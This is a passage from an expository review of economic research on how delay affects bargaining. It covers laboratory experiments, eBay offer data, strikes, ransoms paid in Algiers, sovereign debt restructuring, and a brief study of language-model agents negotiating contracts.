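| Postpones the next round | 3 | One week | One week | 9.5% | 44.4% | 29–36% |
| Postpones the next round | 2 | One week | One week | 89.3% | 45.6% | 29–36% |

Adding a third round should hurt the responder, because the first proposer then makes the last offer. The predicted offer falls by 24 percentage points when delay shrinks the pie, by 73 when it postpones payment and by 80 when the players must wait a real week. The average offer changed by no more than two points in any of these cases, and none of the statistical tests showed an effect.

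The responder's patience may have mattered slightly. When the responder's discount factor rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the average offer rose by 3 points, far less than the predicted 20. The average offer also rose by 3 points when the responder's payment delay fell from a month to a week, but the predicted increase was only 3.4 points because subjects valued the two dates so similarly. The theory was about right on the effect of the shorter delay, though badly wrong about the size of these offers. In each comparison, two of the four statistical tests found a difference.

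This pattern fits Zwick and Mak's conjecture that people find it more legitimate to exploit an advantage that comes from a bargainer's own characteristics, such as patience, than one that comes from the rules, such as making the last offer. They compare this to basketball, where nobody objects if one team has taller players but everyone would object to a sloping court. A simpler explanation is that subjects need several steps of reasoning to see why a third round matters, but can see at once that one player has to wait longer than the other.

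Subjects rejected 12% to 23% of first offers when the pie shrank and 28% to 36% when rejection delayed payment instead. Heggedal and McKay suggest that subjects were less certain how patient their partners were when they faced a real wait. Responders also lost much less by rejecting an offer in those games, 13% to 16% of its value by the subjects' own valuations, compared with 40% or 60% when the pie shrank. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Within each method, Heggedal and McKay found no reliable differences in rejection rates.

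The version with a real week between rounds is the most realistic but the hardest to interpret. Attrition was 42% in the three-round games and 53% in the two-round games, and a computer replaced the missing players, using responses based on the laboratory results. The opening offers are more informative than the later rounds because subjects made them before most of the waiting began.

### A week against a month

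Kim and colleagues postponed payment in a game with no fixed last round. In each of ten games, 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargained in pairs over how to split $50, and they were paid for one of the games. After each rejection, the game had a 25% chance of ending with nothing for either player. If it continued, the rejection delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this.

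All the bargaining took place in one session. A pair that agreed in the third round would leave the laboratory the same day, but one player would be paid after two weeks and the other after two months. This design prevents people from failing to return and gives players no time to change their minds between rounds. It also excludes any effects of living through the delay.

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned players weekly or monthly delays. Players with weekly delays opened by demanding 54.1% of the pie on average, compared with 52.1% for players with monthly delays. The gap widened to 3.2 points in the last five games. Because the delays were assigned at random, the researchers can attribute the difference to patience, but the effect is small.

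A rough calculation suggests that the theory would not predict a much larger gap. Suppose these students valued money a week and a month away as Heggedal and McKay's subjects did. Combined with the 25% risk of termination, their discount factors would be about 0.65 and 0.63. If these stayed constant from round to round, Rubinstein's formula would give the weekly player 63% as first proposer and the monthly player 59%, a gap of about 4 points. Actual demands were much lower than either prediction, mainly because about half of all opening proposals were equal splits.

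Asking for more than an equal split did not clearly raise earnings. Weekly players earned an average of $23.76 per game, before accounting for delay. Kim and colleagues estimate that they could have expected at least $23.88 by always proposing an equal split, because responders accepted more than 95% of such offers.

An earlier experiment by Paola Manzini, published in 2001, had found no effect of patience. As Kim and colleagues describe it, Manzini first measured subjects' discount factors and then had them play a two-round game. They received their money the next day if they agreed at once and a month later if they did not. Proposers knew the responder's measured discount factor, but their offers were almost unrelated to it. Manzini concluded that bargaining distracts people from thinking about time.

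The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kim and colleagues also measured the patience of some of their subjects, but it hardly predicted how much they demanded. The effect appeared only when they compared randomly assigned groups with openly different delays. A proposer can easily understand that the other player has to wait a month. A measured discount factor is harder to use and may not accurately reflect how patient someone is. What a player believes about the other side's patience may therefore matter more than either side's actual patience.

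About three quarters of the games ended in immediate agreement, and the rate stayed between 70% and 80% regardless of the players' delays or who went first. About 90% of pairs agreed before chance ended the game. The 25% risk of the game ending this way was the same for everyone, so the experiment cannot show how quickly people would have settled without it.

### Money today and money next week

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people mind a delay more when it starts today. In one set of games, both players had to wait an extra week for their money, even if they agreed immediately. Weekly and monthly players then both demanded 53.2% on average, so the advantage of patience seemed to depend on money being available the same day. The advantage reappeared when the analysis included only proposals that asked for more than half.

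In another set of games, each rejection delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player, say Karl, was always paid a week later than the other, Ruth. If Karl refuses an offer, he is paid in two weeks instead of one, while if Ruth refuses, she is paid next week instead of today. With a constant discount factor, both delays reduce the value of the money by the same proportion. With present bias, Ruth minds her delay more, so Karl can demand more from her than she can from him. Players in Karl's position demanded 53.3% on average, and players in Ruth's demanded 51.9%. The difference is statistically significant, and it suggests that people expect others to be present biased and take advantage of it.

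A concern for fairness could produce the same result. An equal split is not quite equal if Ruth gets her money today and Karl has to wait a week, so she might offer him more to make up for it. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because few players in her position offered more than half. Such offers made up almost 9% of these players' proposals in the first five games and only 4% in the last five.

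Against opponents like Karl, players with monthly delays and an extra week's wait demanded more than players with weekly delays and no extra wait. Both constant discounting and the simplest model of present bias predict the opposite. Kim and colleagues suggest that impatience may decline gradually with distance in time, but they treat this as tentative because the comparison is between subjects from different sessions.

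### A chance that the game ends

In 1992, Zwick, Rapoport and Howard replaced discounting with a risk that bargaining would collapse after a rejection. Zwick and Mak report that the results resembled those of the 1990 experiment by Weg and colleagues, in which equal earnings explained the agreements better than Rubinstein's theory did. When delay brings only a risk of collapse, the money keeps its full value for those who reach a deal, so equal earnings always mean an equal split. In theory, a 50% chance of collapse after each rejection would give the first proposer two thirds.

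Because the risk is the same for both players, this method can't show whether the more patient player gets a better deal. In Kim and colleagues' game, the 25% risk alone would give the first proposer 57% if neither player minded waiting for money. The average demand was 53%.

### When waiting pays

If people simply wanted to finish quickly, they would also agree early when the pie was growing. Anderhub, Güth and Marchand (2002), in *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games*, tested this with 70 participants in Berlin, who each played 48 games of up to three rounds. The pie could shrink, grow, or be largest or smallest in the middle round. In half the games, a proposer could also declare any offer final, and both players got nothing if the responder refused it.

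Under the usual rules, the theory predicts that players will agree when the pie is largest, but the option of a final offer can lead them to agree earlier. Suppose the pie grows from 10 to 20 to 30 and Ruth makes the first offer. If she lets the first round pass, Karl can make a final offer in the second and keep nearly all of the 20. She therefore does better to make a final offer immediately and keep 9 of the 10. Both know that 30 will be available two rounds later, but Ruth can't ensure that Karl will wait for it. The theory predicts that they will agree immediately and lose two thirds of what they could have shared.

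The table uses the counts that Anderhub and colleagues give for all 210 games of each kind.

| Pie in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Usual rules: agreed when the pie was largest | Usual rules: no deal | Final offers allowed: agreed when the pie was largest | Final offers allowed: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 80% | 4% | 82% | 13% |
| 10, 20, 30 | 85% | 7% | 69% | 19% |
| 10, 25, 10 | 88% | 4% | 78% | 16% |
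| 25, 10, 25 | 88% | 12% | 79% | 21% |

Players usually waited when waiting could earn them more. Even when final offers were possible, 69% of pairs held out for the full 30, and they did so more often after the first series of games. First proposers in these games did better on average by trusting the other player. They earned 12 points, including the games that ended with nothing, compared with the 9 they could have had by following the theory.

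Players seem to have used low offers to show that they wanted to wait. When the pie was growing under the usual rules, proposers demanded 80% of the 10 in the first round, 66% of the 20 in the second and 54% of the 30 in the third. Proposers hardly ever made a final offer in the first round when the pie was growing, but did so about 70% of the time when it was shrinking.

Once the pie reached its largest size, the players divided it almost equally. The proposer got 55% or less on average, although the theory predicts that the proposer gets 29 of the 30 in the last round of a growing pie. Anderhub and colleagues conclude that fairness and efficiency guided the players more than strategic calculation did.

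The stakes were low, since a pie of 30 points was worth 1.50 German marks. The next round followed within the same session, so players who waited for a larger pie had to trust each other but did not need much patience.

### A pause that changes the buyer's mind

All these experiments fix in advance how much the players can share in each round. But in a sale, the pie depends on how much the buyer values the good, and a delay might change that value. Preyas Desai of Duke University and Pranav Jindal of the Indian School of Business tested this with mugs, tumblers and USB drives, as Duke's Fuqua School of Business reports in *When Waiting Pays*. In some negotiations, the seller paused unexpectedly, for example to take a phone call.

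In one experiment, 64% of people bought the product at a fixed price, compared with 87% when they bargained and the seller paused. Bargaining without a pause gave about the same results as a fixed price, so the pause seems to have led more people to buy. A longer pause of 90 seconds sometimes raised the price too. But buyers who knew about the delay in advance were no more likely to buy than usual.

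Desai suggests that buyers who wait longer than they had planned may conclude that they really want the product, or may not want to waste the time they have already spent. Some buyers also said they liked having time to think. Waiting makes the pie bigger if buyers use the time to discover that the product suits them, but if they pay more only because they have already waited, the seller may gain at their expense.

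Desai and Jindal estimate that up to 40% of the extra profit from bargaining with delays came from buyers valuing the product more. The effect depends on surprise, so it doesn't contradict models in which the players foresee every delay. A seller may also find it hard to repeat the effect with the same customers.

### Removing discounting from the instructions

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) removed discounting altogether, with language models as the buyers and sellers. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how high demand was likely to be. Liang and Xu compared 540 negotiations in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9 with 540 in which the instructions did not mention discounting. The models always had at most ten rounds and earned nothing if they failed to agree. Without discounting, the average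 number of rounds rose from 3.4 to 4.0, and agreements in the first round fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. In both conditions, about 98% of negotiations ended in agreement, and the models obtained about 95% of the possible surplus before any discounting.

The change in speed is in the direction we would expect if costly delay encourages early agreement. But a discount factor in a prompt is only an instruction, since the models do not have to wait for money. Liang and Xu also point out that they simultaneously removed the payoff formula, the idea of patience and the hint that time mattered, so they use the test to check their other findings, not to explain why the models took longer. The result is useful to a firm that writes instructions for such agents, but it is weak evidence about people, who bring their own impatience and sense of fairness to a negotiation.

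### Effects on timing and on division

None of these experiments with human subjects removed only the cost of delay, but two of Anderhub and colleagues' games come close. Under the usual rules, when the pie fell from 30 to 20 to 10, 80% of pairs agreed in the first round. When it went from 25 to 10 and back to 25, a pair could disagree twice and still share the full amount, and only half agreed in the first round. Opening offers were similar, at 45% of the pie in the first game and 43% in the second. Responders seem to have refused more often because they expected to lose less by waiting. In theory they should have been more willing to accept, because the other player would make the last offer on the full 25. They also took a risk by refusing, since 12% of pairs in this game never agreed, compared with 4% when the pie kept shrinking.

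The division of the pie responded much less to the loss from delay. In Heggedal and McKay's games, average opening offers stayed between 42% and 50%, although the theory predicted offers ranging from 9.5% to 89%. Patience raised the opening demands of Kim and colleagues' subjects by at most two or three points. People do seem to consider whether waiting will leave them with more or less to share, and this affects when they settle. But they use the loss from delay to claim much less than Ruth could in theory.

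## Delay in real negotiations

Delay is harder to study in real negotiations than in experiments, where the researcher sets how much the pie shrinks after each rejection. Someone who studies a strike or a house sale usually knows when the parties settled and on what terms, but not what the deal was worth to each side, how impatient they were, or what they knew about each other. Many records also omit the talks that failed.

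### Inferring the cost of delay

The length of a negotiation is a poor guide to how much the players lose by delaying. When Ruth and Karl could only say "low" or "high", more patient players took longer to agree but expected the same loss. When players agree at once, the loss they would face from waiting affects only the terms of the deal, and nobody can work out that loss from the price without knowing the size of the pie.

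The effect of delay on price is also hard to measure. Suppose Ruth sells two boats, each to a buyer who would pay up to 60. She asks 50 for the first and sells it immediately. She thinks the second buyer would pay more, so she asks 80, then accepts 55 a month later. Waiting brought the second price down from 80 to 55, but in her records the boat that took longer sold for more. Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018), in *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, use a similar example to explain why simply comparing prices can hide the effect of delay.

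Random assignment would solve this problem, but nobody can randomly assign the length of a strike. Economists instead look for an instrument, something that lengthens some negotiations and affects their outcomes only through that delay.

A list of completed sales also leaves out the negotiations that failed. If a long wait drives away half the buyers, the list includes only buyers who stayed, so it can't show how many deals the wait destroyed.

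### Offers on eBay

eBay's Best Offer feature works much like Rubinstein's game. A buyer can pay the listed price or make an offer, and the seller then has 48 hours to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. The buyer has the same choice after a counteroffer, and each side can make up to three offers. Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake, Bradley Larsen and Steven Tadelis published data from this feature in 2020, including failed negotiations and the timing of offers. According to NBER, the US research organization that hosts the files, they cover 98 million listings from May 2012 to June 2013.

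Backus and Tadelis (2020) report in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* that about 17% of negotiations end in immediate agreement after the buyer's first offer. The journal article by all four researchers puts the figure at about a third. By either count, most negotiations do not end in the immediate agreement that the model with complete information predicts.

Some patterns do fit the theory. Buyers who choose slower shipping, and so may be more patient, get lower prices, although they may just be more careful with money. When an item costs less than $50, buyers are more likely to pay the asking price without haggling, and sellers are more likely to accept an offer than to counter it. Backus and Tadelis take this as a sign that each round of haggling has a fixed cost, which matters more when there is less to gain.

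Other patterns are harder to explain. Suppose a seller asks 100 and a buyer offers 60. The seller is especially likely to reply with 80, halfway between the two. Buyers also accept such offers more readily than slightly better ones, so a buyer may be less likely to accept 78 than 80. This is puzzling because the midpoint depends only on the last two offers. If the seller had started at 120, the midpoint would have been 90.

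*Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same preference for the midpoint in seven settings, including used-car sales, injury claims and trade-tariff talks. It also shows that this preference can occur in equilibrium when both sides have private information, so the pattern alone does not prove that bargainers are following a fairness norm.

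Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, studied negotiations in which the seller answered the buyer's first offer with a counteroffer. Only 30% of the negotiations in their main sample ended in a sale to that buyer. The other 70% were not all wasted opportunities, because the seller may have valued the item more than the buyer did or found someone else to buy it.

At least some failures were avoidable, however. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not yet mobile users, add a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, compared the two groups and found that messages reduced failures by 14% among people who used them because of the change. The buyers and sellers whom messages helped reach a deal must have had something to gain from one.

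Fong and Waisman mainly asked how people respond when the other side makes them wait. Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counteroffer and buyers a little over 6, but half of all counteroffers came within about an hour and a half. Slow replies may go with unusual items or difficult opponents, so Fong and Waisman used as an instrument the time the same person had taken at the same stage of their previous negotiation, with a different opponent and item. Someone who was rarely online during one negotiation will probably be slow in the next one too, whatever the item.

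The table shows the estimated effects of doubling the delay. The changes in the first four rows are in percentage points.

| Outcome | When the seller takes twice as long | When the buyer takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| The other side accepts | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| The other side makes a counteroffer | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| The other side declines | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| The item sells to this buyer | −1.3 | No clear effect |
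| Final price, if it sells | About $0.74 higher | No clear effect |

Fong and Waisman describe the fall in sales as 4.4%, since 1.3 percentage points is 4.4% of the average chance of a sale. They appear to treat a one-unit increase on a natural logarithmic scale as a doubling, but it is an increase by a factor of 2.7. If so, a true doubling would reduce sales by about 3%.

The effects are small, but they exist even for items listed below $30 and for delays under six hours. The instrument works only if a seller's slowness in one negotiation is unrelated to anything else that might put off the next buyer. This may not always be true. For example, a seller short of time may also write curt messages, and the data don't include their text.

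Fong and Waisman think the results fit Cramton's model, in which players with less to gain wait longer. Sellers who asked for more than similar goods cost tended to reply later, as did buyers who offered less. If a slow seller seems to value the item highly, the buyer has less reason to keep bargaining. But Fong and Waisman can't tell whether impatience for the money makes this signal credible. Delay could also reveal how patient someone is, or a buyer might lose interest while waiting.

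Ordinary interest is far too small to explain the effect. At 10% a year, waiting 5.4 hours for $100 costs about 0.6 cents. In Cramton's example, the players lost about a quarter of the gain by waiting three years before the first offer. To lose as much in 5.4 hours, they would need a discount rate of 5% to 6% an hour. If waiting hurts buyers and sellers on eBay, the harm must come from something else, such as annoyance or the risk that the other side will find a better deal.

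The instrument isolates delay unrelated to the item, such as when a seller is offline, so the estimates show how buyers respond to a wait but not why sellers make them wait. The eBay evidence counts against complete information as a general description of these sales and fits private information on both sides. But we don't observe what the items were worth to the buyers and sellers, so we can't say how much value the delays and failed negotiations destroyed.

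### Strikes and wages

A strike is a costly form of delay. If a firm knows its profits and the union doesn't, the union may learn about them from a strike. A profitable firm would rather pay a high wage than lose production, while a less profitable one can endure a strike to show that it can't pay that wage. Longer strikes should then end in lower wages.

*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares three kinds of model with earlier findings on strikes in the United States and Canada. In a screening model, the union gradually lowers its demand to find out what the firm can pay. In a signaling model, the firm delays its offer to prove that its profits are low. The third kind is a war of attrition. The paper works out what each kind implies about how often strikes occur, how long they last, how quickly they settle and what wages follow.

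Studies conflict on whether longer strikes lead to lower wages. Ambrus and colleagues report that Sheena McConnell's 1989 study of US contracts from 1970 to 1981 found lower wages after longer strikes, but that the result depended on how McConnell specified the statistical model. They also report that David Card's 1990 study of Canadian contracts from 1964 to 1985 found almost no relationship. Card's *An Empirical Study of Strikes and Wages*, which used more than 2,000 agreements from Canadian manufacturing, found that real wages were unrelated to whether a strike occurred or how long it lasted. It also found that strikes did not affect wages in later contracts.

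A firm could still gain by holding out, despite these results. Suppose that in one industry firms pay $24 an hour if they settle peacefully and $22 after a six-week strike. In a more profitable industry, the figures are $28 and $26. A strike lowers the wage by $2 in both. But if three quarters of the peaceful settlements are in the first industry and three quarters of the strikes are in the second, the average wage is $25 with or without a strike. Researchers can allow for differences between industries, but what each union believed about its own firm's profits is harder to allow for.

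The length of a strike is also an imperfect measure of delay. US workers can often stay at work under an expired contract while talks continue, so a one-week strike may follow months of bargaining. The cost of a strike can also change over time. For example, a firm with a month's stock in its warehouse may lose little at first and a great deal later. The union's bargaining position would then improve during the strike, which could offset the effect of what it learned about the firm's profits.

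Other tests were more favorable to the theory. *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* (Tracy, 1986) examined major US negotiations from 1973 to 1977 and found some support for a model in which the union is unsure how profitable the firm will be. *An Empirical Study of the Adverse Selection Model of Strikes* (Fisher, 1991) criticized earlier studies for using industry averages instead of data on individual firms, and for not considering that they might have confused the causes of strikes with their effects. Fisher found support for the theory's main predictions in data on the firms behind 2,459 Canadian contracts from 1964 to 1985.

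Card and Fisher both studied Canadian contracts but tested different predictions. Fisher statistically modeled whether a strike occurred, while Card examined the link between strikes and wages. Uncertainty about profits could make strikes more likely even if their length had little effect on wages.

A war of attrition could produce this combination. Suppose the union and the firm each demand 60% of the surplus and give in at the same constant rate. Whoever gives in gets 40%, and the union is as likely to be the side that gives in when a strike ends in the first week as when it ends in the tenth. The average wage would be the same after long and short strikes. Card's findings therefore count against models in which a strike mainly reveals low profits, but they don't rule out private information about how stubborn each side is. Strike models with complete information are even harder to test,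 because they allow many combinations of wage and strike length.

### Ransoms in Algiers

Records of old ransom payments include information that only one side had at the time, which is usually missing from strike data. In the 16th and 17th centuries, pirates based in Algiers captured many Spaniards and sold them as slaves. Spanish missions sailed to Algiers to buy the captives' freedom, often with money from their families. Ambrus and colleagues used notaries' records of 22 missions between 1575 and 1692, which ransomed 4,680 people.

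The slave owners could guess a captive's rank from clothes and possessions, but they did not know how much money the family had sent. The missions had instructions to delay, and to pretend not to care about the captives they most wanted, because owners would then often accept less. Ambrus and colleagues found how much money was sent for 908 of the captives, so they could compare captives for whom the missions had similar amounts to spend.

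In a simple comparison, each extra year in captivity was associated with a ransom about 1.2% lower, compared with 0.6% for each extra year of age at capture. This may understate the effect of delay, because owners who overestimated a captive's value may have held out longer and still received more.

Ambrus and colleagues used geography as an instrument for time in captivity. The missions were based in three Spanish ports and two inland cities. Letters from Algiers traveled inland from these bases at about 13 kilometers a day at best, and the family's money had to make the journey back. Captives from remote towns therefore tended to be held longer, for reasons unrelated to how much their families would pay. Using this difference, Ambrus and colleagues estimate that an extra year in captivity reduced the ransom by about 6% to 8%. Estimates from mainland Castile alone were generally larger but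 less precise.

This method assumes that the owners could not tell slow mail from hard bargaining. If they had known the money was on its way, they would have had no reason to lower the price. Two checks support the assumption. Families far from the bases did not send less money than families close to them, and the distance from a captive's home to Algiers, which an owner could have judged more easily, was unrelated to both the time in captivity and the ransom. Hardship might also have reduced a captive's value faster than normal aging would, but Ambrus and colleagues cite evidence that owners generally protected the people they hoped to ransom.

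They then fitted a model in which the owner names a price each time a mission arrives and lowers it after a refusal, as Ruth did when she could not commit to a price for her boat. Missions came about every three years. At the estimated interest rate and loss of value in captivity, waiting that long would reduce a captive's value to the Spanish buyers by roughly a quarter. The first price was about 65% of the median captive's value to them, and by the sixth mission the price had fallen to about 40%. The Spaniards accepted the first price in 43% of cases.

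With the fitted model, Ambrus and colleagues could also estimate how the gains would have changed under other rules.

| Share of the total gain | Owners lower their price after refusals | Owners sell captives in groups of ten | Owners make one final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 31.5% | 43.4% | 45.1% |
| Spaniards | 54.3% | 47.0% | 36.3% |
| Lost through delay or failure | 14.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |

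Selling captives in groups reduces the loss because high and low values partly cancel out, so the owners are less uncertain about the group's value. A single final offer would earn the owners more, but some captives would never go free.

The delay in this case clearly fits the buyers having private information. The delay does not show whether the owners were testing the buyers with falling prices or the buyers were waiting to prove that they would not pay more, because both kinds of model predict lower prices after a delay. Some of the delay was not strategic, because in the fitted model the money for about 31% of captives had not arrived by the first mission, so the Spaniards could not have accepted any price.

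The records cover only people who were eventually ransomed and omit the prices the missions refused. Ambrus and colleagues had to treat each missed mission as a rejected offer. The estimated loss of 14% therefore depends on the model. It also leaves out the harm captivity did to the captives, except to the extent that other people were willing to pay to free them.

### Governments that stop paying their debts

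When a government defaults, it usually negotiates with its creditors to replace the old debt with new debt on easier terms. *Recovery Before Redemption* (Benjamin and Wright, 2013) covers 112 defaults by 86 countries, which lasted 8.5 years on average, with a median of 7.3 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives 8.5 years late is worth about 44 cents. Creditors lost about half the value of their claims on average, a loss known as a haircut.

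Benjamin and Wright explain these delays with a model in which the country and its creditors know all the facts and the creditors act as one. Agreement is difficult because a country in default has little cash and must pay mostly with new promises, which it may also break.

Suppose a country has no cash today. Next year it will be able to pay 100 if its economy recovers and 40 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the creditors settle today for a promise of 40, they are sure to get it. If they settle for a promise of 100, the country will pay only half the time, so the promise is worth 50 on average. The creditors therefore wait until next year, when they can demand 100 or 40 depending on what has happened, which gives them 70 on average.

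The pie grows because the country's promises become more credible. But unlike the efficient delays in Merlo and Wilson's model, this delay wastes value, since the country can't borrow and may lose output in the meantime. Both sides could gain from signing a contract today that requires the country to pay 100 after a recovery and 40 otherwise, but Benjamin and Wright assume that payments on the new debt can't depend on whether the country recovers.

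Some of the evidence fits this account. Countries did not leave default with much less debt. On average, their debt as a share of national income was about 1 percentage point higher than before the default, and the median country's was 4 points lower. This makes sense if the parties settle once lenders are willing to trust the country with large debts again.

The evidence that countries wait for their economies to recover is weaker. Output was 1.2% below trend on average in the year of default and 0.4% above it in the year of settlement. But only 54% of settlements came when output was above trend, which is close to what chance would produce. Benjamin and Wright therefore also let bargaining power change over time, so that creditors may wait for a stronger position. They chose the values that govern bargaining power to match part of the observed link between default and output, so reproducing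 that link is not independent evidence for the model.

Longer defaults also tended to end in larger haircuts, with a correlation of 0.62. Benjamin and Wright's model produces this pattern because large unpaid debts take longer to settle and leave creditors with larger losses. A model with private information could produce it too, if a country stayed in default to prove that it couldn't pay, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

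Delay can also arise because a country usually owes money to many creditors. In *Holdouts in Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, Pitchford and Wright model creditors who delay because they hope to get better terms than those who settle first, or to let others pay for the negotiations. If creditors are only waiting for the country's promises to become credible, a policy of making them negotiate as a group will not help, because in Benjamin and Wright's model they already do. In Pitchford and Wright's model, collective negotiation reduces delay by more than 60% when a restructuring is simple and cheap. But it doubles the delay when negotiations are complicated and expensive, because each creditor has more reason to leave the work to others.

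Neither model rules out the other, and both problems may occur in the same default. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which offers the creditors refused and why. Benjamin and Wright's data cover the dates of defaults and settlements, the losses and the state of the economy, but not the offers made in between.
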